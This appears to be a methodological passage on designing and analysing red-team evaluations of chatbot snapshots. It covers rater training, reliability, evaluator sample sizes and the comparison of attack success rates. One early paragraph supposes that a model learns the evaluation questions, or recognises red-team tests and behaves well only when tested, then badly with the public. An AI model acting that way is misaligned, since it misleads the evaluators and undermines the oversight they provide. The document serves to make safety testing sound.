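Red-teamers need some time without instructions, because they evidently go where instructions send them. Weidinger and colleagues argue from a map of conversation topics that STAR, which generated specific instructions for every conversation, covered its subject broadly and with little clustering. But by their own counts, 56% of the STAR conversations fall into just three of the twenty topic groups, compared with 52% for the Anthropic campaign and 43% for a public event at DEF CON. STAR's three groups were gender bias, racism and medical topics, roughly what the instructions had asked for.

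The split does not fully answer the objection. Hours spent on the core cannot be spent on exploration, and a team with two days left before a launch would probably do better to skip the core. Improvised conversations are also a poor basis for comparing snapshots, because evaluators may approach each snapshot differently. The core produces a single percentage, which is easier to present than a list of strange conversations, so managers may pay attention only to the core.

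A model may also learn the core questions, either from saved conversations in its training data or through its developer's choice of training methods. Rewording the questions helps against simple memorisation but can change their meaning, as it did in Anthropic's tests of task preferences. It is safer to write several questions on each topic and retire some after every round.

The improvised conversations provide a partial check. If failures fall by half in the core but hardly at all in the improvised conversations, the improvement is probably specific to the core. But the protocol has no remedy if the model recognises anything a red-teamer writes as a test, in which case it may behave well in both kinds of conversation and badly with the public.

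### Upsetting work and shared mistakes

Red-teamers and raters can spend whole days on abuse, violence and suicide. With a fixed core, evaluators cannot steer away from a subject that upsets them. STAR built rest and opt-outs into its tasks and paid people for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush.

Exhaustion harms the measurement as well as the people. *Reliability in Healthcare Simulation Setting* describes a study in which actors played the parents or grandparents of a child with delayed speech. The emotional workload tired them and made their performances less reliable.

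Opting out can conflict with random assignment. If evaluators could drop a conversation whenever it became unpleasant, the worse snapshot would lose its worst transcripts. Evaluators should therefore choose which subjects to avoid before the software assigns any conversations. They must still be free to stop at any time, but the unfinished transcript should stay in the data, and raters should score the part that exists.

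Training may also teach every rater the same mistake. If the trainer believes that a disclaimer makes dangerous advice acceptable, the certified raters will agree on this almost perfectly, which will raise kappa but make the scores less accurate. They will agree partly because anyone who disagreed failed the certification test.

The team can give a random sample of transcripts to people who did not take the raters' training course, including specialists and members of the groups the transcripts are about. If these reviewers keep disagreeing with the certified raters on one kind of reply, staff should read both sides' reasons and reconsider the scoring rule for it. The comparison cannot show who is right, but without it the developer might never learn that the rule is disputed.

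### Two weeks with two snapshots

Suppose a developer has ten working days to compare an old snapshot of a chatbot with a retrained one. The team has twelve evaluators, four of them new, and six raters who hold no conversations. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The first two days are for training. Everyone lists subjects to avoid, the evaluators practise on an unrelated model, and the raters score transcripts that experts have already discussed.

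From day three to day eight, each evaluator holds eight conversations a day, four from the core and four improvised. Half are with each snapshot, in random order. The 48 core questions are the 24 from the previous round and 24 that nobody has tried on either snapshot. Each core question goes to three evaluators, who each put it to both snapshots.

The raters start on day four and finish on day nine. Two of them score each of the 576 transcripts, and a third settles disagreements. All six raters also rescore 30 anchor transcripts from the previous round, which are mixed in with the new ones.

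On the last morning, before anyone sees the results, the evaluators guess which snapshot is newer. Nine of the twelve are right. Random guessing would produce at least nine right answers about 7% of the time, so the snapshots may not have been well hidden. The developer then opens the results:

| Conversations | Failures, old snapshot | Failures, new snapshot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Core, questions used before | 22 of 72 (31%) | 9 of 72 (13%) |
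| Core, unused questions | 21 of 72 (29%) | 17 of 72 (24%) |
| Improvised | 50 of 144 (35%) | 46 of 144 (32%) |

In the core as a whole, failures fell by 40%, from 43 to 26. Most of that drop was on questions that the team had used before. The drop from 21 to 17 on the unused questions could easily be due to chance, and results in the improvised conversations barely changed. The most likely explanation is that the retraining improved the snapshot's responses to the old questions without making it much safer in general.

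Regression to the mean cannot explain the fall on the old questions, because the team put all 24 to both snapshots again, not just those that had caused failures. The four newcomers got roughly the same pattern as the veterans, so earlier practice on the old snapshot probably isn't the cause either.

The raters now count 14 of the 30 anchors as failures, up from 12 in the previous round. They may have become slightly stricter, or the increase may be due to chance. Greater strictness would not explain the difference between the snapshots, because the same raters scored both in the same week. It would affect a comparison of the new snapshot's rate with a figure from the previous round.

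While improvising, three evaluators also found that both snapshots sometimes encouraged users to stop taking prescribed medicine. No core question covered this, so the team writes two for the next round.

The exercise takes about 650 hours of work, including 216 for training evaluators and just over 190 for scoring. The same 576 conversations would have taken about 240 hours if untrained evaluators had scored their own during the conversation. After seeing the results, the developer sends the new snapshot back for more training and publishes all three rows of the table. If it had saved the 410 hours by reusing only the old questions, it might have announced that failures had fallen by more than half.

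## How many evaluators and repeat conversations are needed

The two-week example used twelve evaluators and 576 conversations. How many a developer needs depends on how much the evaluators differ and how small an improvement the developer wants to detect. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory partly to answer such questions. It splits the variation in scores by source. Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is a standard account of the theory.

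Analysts first estimate the variance components, usually from a small pilot. They then use those estimates to predict how reliable other designs would be, without collecting more data.

### Estimating the variance components

In an invented pilot, five evaluators each hold five conversations with each of two snapshots, and the same raters score all 50 transcripts from 0 to 4. The five scores for the same evaluator and snapshot differ because of chance, choice of topic and inconsistent scoring. This is the remaining variance, which the other components don't explain, and here it is 0.55.

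The analyst then averages the five scores for each pairing of evaluator and snapshot. Removing the variation due to the evaluators' general skill and the snapshots' general safety leaves a variance of 0.21 among these ten averages. The remainder accounts for 0.55/5 = 0.11 of this, because each average covers five conversations, and the other 0.10 is the interaction between snapshot and evaluator. Similar subtractions give variances of 0.10 for evaluators and 0.20 for snapshots.

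The subtraction works only because each evaluator repeated the exercise. With one conversation per pairing, the analyst could not separate the interaction from chance. For the same reason, Anand (2026) ran every AI judge three times in *Ask Which, Not How Good*.

### Predicting the reliability of other designs

Reliability here is the share of variance in the snapshots' average scores that reflects real differences between them:

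> reliability = snapshot variance / (snapshot variance + error)

If *k* evaluators test every snapshot and hold *n* conversations with each one between them, then

> error = interaction/*k* + remainder/*n*

For five evaluators and 20 conversations per snapshot, the error is 0.10/5 + 0.55/20 = 0.0475. The reliability is 0.20/0.2475, or 0.81.

If each snapshot has its own *k* evaluators, differences in their general skill no longer cancel out, so the error is larger:

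> error = (evaluator + interaction)/*k* + remainder/*n*

| Evaluators | 20 conversations per snapshot | 100 per snapshot | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, testing every snapshot | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 2, testing every snapshot | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 5, testing every snapshot | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| 10, testing every snapshot | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 2 different people for each snapshot | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

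Two evaluators cannot exceed 0.80, however many conversations they hold, while five reach 0.81 with 20 conversations per snapshot. Additional conversations measure more precisely how those two evaluators fare against each snapshot, but not how anyone else would.

Anand measured the same kind of ceiling for AI judges, using 42 AI systems and several sets of questions. On the MT-Bench set, a single current judge could not reach a reliability of 0.80 with any number of questions, but five judges could with thirty questions. Having judges choose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one helped even more. It raised the ceiling for a single judge to 0.986, although a system gained 8.6 percentage points from having its answer shown first. A red team could also have raters compare transcripts in pairs, but this would not reduce differences between the evaluators who held the conversations.

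Ignoring such a ceiling does more harm as the data grow. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) simulated comparisons of chatbots scored by one AI judge with one prompt. Ordinary 95% intervals worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the target value only 78% of the time because they had narrowed around a single judge's scores.

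The ceiling also depends on what the developer wants to claim. *Beyond classical metrics*, a paper on physiological measurements, explains that reliability is always relative to the conditions that researchers want to generalise to. If the developer wants to know only how the snapshots fare against these two evaluators, the interaction counts as part of what is being measured rather than as error. With 20 conversations per snapshot, reliability is then 0.90 instead of 0.72. But members of the public will use the model, not just those two evaluators, so the lower figure is usually the relevant one.

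### Dividing the budget

New evaluators need training, so hiring more of them is not always the best use of money. If training one person takes *c* hours, and holding and scoring one conversation with each snapshot takes *d* hours, the most efficient number of conversations per evaluator with each snapshot is

> √[(*c*/*d*) × (remainder/interaction)]

With 16 hours of training per evaluator and 1.5 hours for each pair of conversations, this comes to about eight conversations per evaluator with each snapshot. In the two-week example, each evaluator held 24. Under these assumptions, 22 evaluators holding eight each would take about as many hours in total as twelve holding 24 each, and would reduce the error by a quarter.

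A similar calculation can prevent overspending. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score. Using three judges and three prompt wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. The largest design cost 120 times as much as the original and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

### The smallest difference a design can detect

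Reliability depends on how much the snapshots happen to differ, as well as on the quality of the test. If successive snapshots are so similar that their variance is 0.05 instead of 0.20, the reliability of the five-evaluator design falls from 0.81 to 0.51 although the test is the same. Anand therefore prefers to report the smallest difference that would count as statistically significant:

> smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error)

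With 20 conversations per snapshot, this is 0.77 points on the 0-to-4 scale for two shared evaluators, 0.60 for five and 0.54 for ten. With two different evaluators for each snapshot, it is 0.99.

These figures are optimistic for planning. If the true difference is exactly 0.60, the five-evaluator test will produce a significant result only about half the time. An 80% chance requires raising the multiplier from 1.96 to about 2.8, which means the true difference has to be 0.86 points.

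Published improvements are often smaller than such limits. Anand collected 17 reported improvements on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to a 0-to-5 scale. All were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference a single judge could detect using all 80 questions. However, Anand calculated that limit using a generic scoring guide, and judges distinguish systems somewhat better with MT-Bench's own guide.

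### How many evaluators it takes to find a failure

Looking for failures requires a different calculation, because only one evaluator has to find each failure. Suppose one evaluator in ten has a style that reveals a particular failure. The chance that *k* randomly chosen evaluators all miss it is 0.9ᵏ, which is 35% for ten evaluators and 10% for 22.

The formula assumes that anyone with the right style will find the failure. If such a person finds it in only 20% of conversations, the chance of missing it is higher:

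> chance of a miss = (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8ᵐ)ᵏ

Here *m* is the number of conversations per evaluator. For 20 conversations in total, the chance of missing the failure is 90% with one evaluator, 83% with two and 67% with twenty. Even twenty evaluators will probably miss it, but having one evaluator hold all 20 conversations is much worse.

The evaluators must also be drawn independently from a varied population. Anthropic's 324 crowdworkers missed types of attack that its own researchers later found. If one in a hundred crowdworkers could find a given type, the chance that all 324 would miss it was 0.99³²⁴, or about 4%. The missed attacks therefore probably required knowledge or habits that very few crowdworkers had. Hiring a few people with different backgrounds would have been more useful than hiring another 300 from the same marketplace.

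### Comparing success rates from different teams

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The quantities behind the two rates must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

A published comparison of two attack methods was incoherent because it gave them unequal numbers of tries. The new method had 392 tries at each request and a reported success rate of 89%, while the older one had a single try and a rate of 31%. Extra tries can make a large difference by themselves. One study reported that Llama 2 complied with 31% of a set of plain harmful requests when asked once. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on the same requests with 50 tries, although their settings and judge also differed.

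Validity can fail because of the requests or the scoring. Some of the supposedly harmful requests in that set were innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Scoring can distort a comparison even when the same judge scores both models, because the judge may make different errors on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula:

> measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

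In their example, attacks succeed against both models 50% of the time and the judge is right about 80% of each model's replies, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the real successes against the first model and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless replies, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. A developer who knows the judge's error rates for each model can reverse the formula to recover the true rate of 50%. Estimating those error rates requires a sample of correctly labelled replies from each model.

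NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of governments, advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. This is good advice, but the example shows that it is not enough. The guide also does not cover red-teaming or the interpretation of results.

Suppose one team succeeds in 60 of 200 conversations with the March snapshot, and another succeeds in 40 of 200 with the April snapshot. Before calling this an improvement, the developer has to check that both teams used the same definition of success, covered the same topics and had the same number of tries. If the definitions differed, raters can rescore the transcripts. If one team saw two replies per turn and the other saw one, rescoring cannot fully correct for this, because each choice of reply affected the rest of the conversation.

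Next, the developer has people check a sample of transcripts from each snapshot for scoring errors. Even if both checks turn out well, the teams may differ in skill. An analyst who treats the conversations as independent will report a fall of 10 percentage points with a margin of error of ±8.4. If each team had five evaluators and differences between evaluators accounted for 5% of the variance, the design effect widens the margin to ±14.5, so there may have been no improvement. If both snapshots are still available, the best remedy is to have each team test the other team's snapshot.

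### Better ratings or more conversations

Clinical trials face the same choice between improving a measurement and collecting more data. In *Penny-wise and pound-foolish*, Perkins, Wyatt and Bartko (2000) calculated that the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the reliability of its ratings. A trial that would need 100 patients with perfect ratings needs 143 at a reliability of 0.7 and 111 at 0.9, so raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the number by 22%. Averaging two ratings that each have a reliability of 0.7 gives a reliability of about 0.82. Perkins and colleagues conclude that better training and second ratings are worth their cost.

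Recruiting another patient costs much more than holding another conversation with a model, though. Suppose a conversation takes 25 minutes to hold and 10 to score. A second rating adds 29% to the time each conversation takes, but reduces the number of conversations needed by only 15%. The developer would do better to hold more conversations and get second ratings for a sample, to check agreement. In *Silence is golden, but my measures still see*, Woolf, Pedder and colleagues similarly argue that cheaper but noisier measures can be more cost-effective in large, simple trials.

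Second ratings are more valuable when the developer wants to know how opinions of a reply vary. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated model comparisons using 350 conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. When the simulation accounted for the same people rating many conversations, the best number of ratings per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on one measure of how closely a model matched the spread of opinion. Few red teams could collect that many ratings for every transcript, but some could for a small set of disputed ones.

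More data cannot correct every kind of error. *Measurement Error in Continuous Endpoints in Randomised Trials* (2018) explains that random error makes a treatment effect harder to detect without biasing the estimate, but error that differs between the treatment groups can bias it substantially. If raters are more lenient towards the new snapshot, adding conversations will narrow the confidence interval without removing the bias.

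### How far to trust a pilot

A small pilot gives poor estimates of the variance components. In the invented pilot with five evaluators and two snapshots, the estimated interaction variance was 0.10, but its 95% interval runs from zero to about 1.6. If the other estimates are right, the reliability of the five-evaluator design with 20 conversations per snapshot could be anywhere from 0.37 to 0.88.

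The snapshot variance is even less certain, because two snapshots provide only one difference to estimate it from. *Reliability of a pressure pain threshold protocol* cites simulations suggesting that, in clinical measurement, precision improves until a study has about 40 to 50 participants. Snapshots correspond to participants here, and few developers have 40 snapshots to test. This is another reason to plan with the smallest detectable difference, which does not depend on the snapshot variance.

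A rough pilot can still show which change would help most. In one of Messing's tests, a small pilot led to broadly the same recommendations as a study eight times larger. On the safety benchmark, terms involving the judge accounted for 73% of the variance. When Messing left out each of the three judges in turn, that share ranged from 68% to 83%, so its exact size was uncertain, but adding judges was clearly a good idea. A developer can also combine data from several rounds, as long as the conditions stay similar.

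A small sample can easily miss rare failures. If a snapshot fails in one conversation in 200, a team that holds 20 conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. The usual formula then gives a failure rate of 0% with a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty. If there are no failures in *n* independent conversations, the failure rate is at most about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A developer therefore needs about 300 conversations without a failure to claim a rate below 1%, and more if a few evaluators held most of them.

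For yes-or-no results, Keller and colleagues demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the components on a scale suited to probabilities. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes their work, notes that these models can give more precise estimates but need more assumptions. The models cannot make up for a lack of observed failures.

The variance components also change as the model changes. Suppose that ten evaluators each succeed in 40% of conversations with an early snapshot. After retraining, nine of them never succeed and the tenth still succeeds 40% of the time. The overall rate has fallen to 4%, but differences between evaluators now account for 37.5% of the variance instead of none. If each evaluator then holds 20 conversations, the 200 conversations provide about as much information as 25 independent ones, whereas a developer who planned the test using the earlier components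 would expect them to provide as much as 200. Safety training may often have this effect, because it removes the failures that everybody finds before those that only a few people can find.

### Figures to publish with a claimed improvement

Many published comparisons omit the information that readers need to judge them. Anand examined papers that compared AI systems using AI judges, and found that only about a fifth stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation. Fewer than half reported any measure of uncertainty. A developer who claims that a new snapshot is safer should publish the instructions and each evaluator's workload, as the protocol requires, along with:

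- the definition of success, the topics covered and the number of tries
- each evaluator's average result for each snapshot, without names
- the variance components and their uncertainty
- the raters' error rates on each snapshot, measured on a sample that experts have labelled
- the change in the score when the team tested an unchanged snapshot twice
- the smallest difference that the design could detect, calculated before the test
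- how many evaluators found each type of failure

The last figure helps readers judge how much the team may have missed. If most types of failure were each found by only one evaluator, another evaluator would probably have found more.

The averages for individual evaluators take up little space and let readers check the main claim. In this invented example, five evaluators each held 20 conversations with each snapshot, and higher scores mean more successful attacks.

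| Evaluator | Old snapshot | New snapshot | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Average | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

If the developer published only the two averages and the number of conversations behind each (100), a reader who used the variances from the pilot and treated the conversations as independent would calculate an improvement of 0.4 ± 0.24. But the improvements for the five evaluators have a standard deviation of 0.38, so their average has a standard error of 0.38/√5 = 0.17. With only five evaluators, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, which gives 0.4 ± 0.47. The new snapshot may well be safer, but this interval includes zero, so the developer needs more evaluators to establish it.
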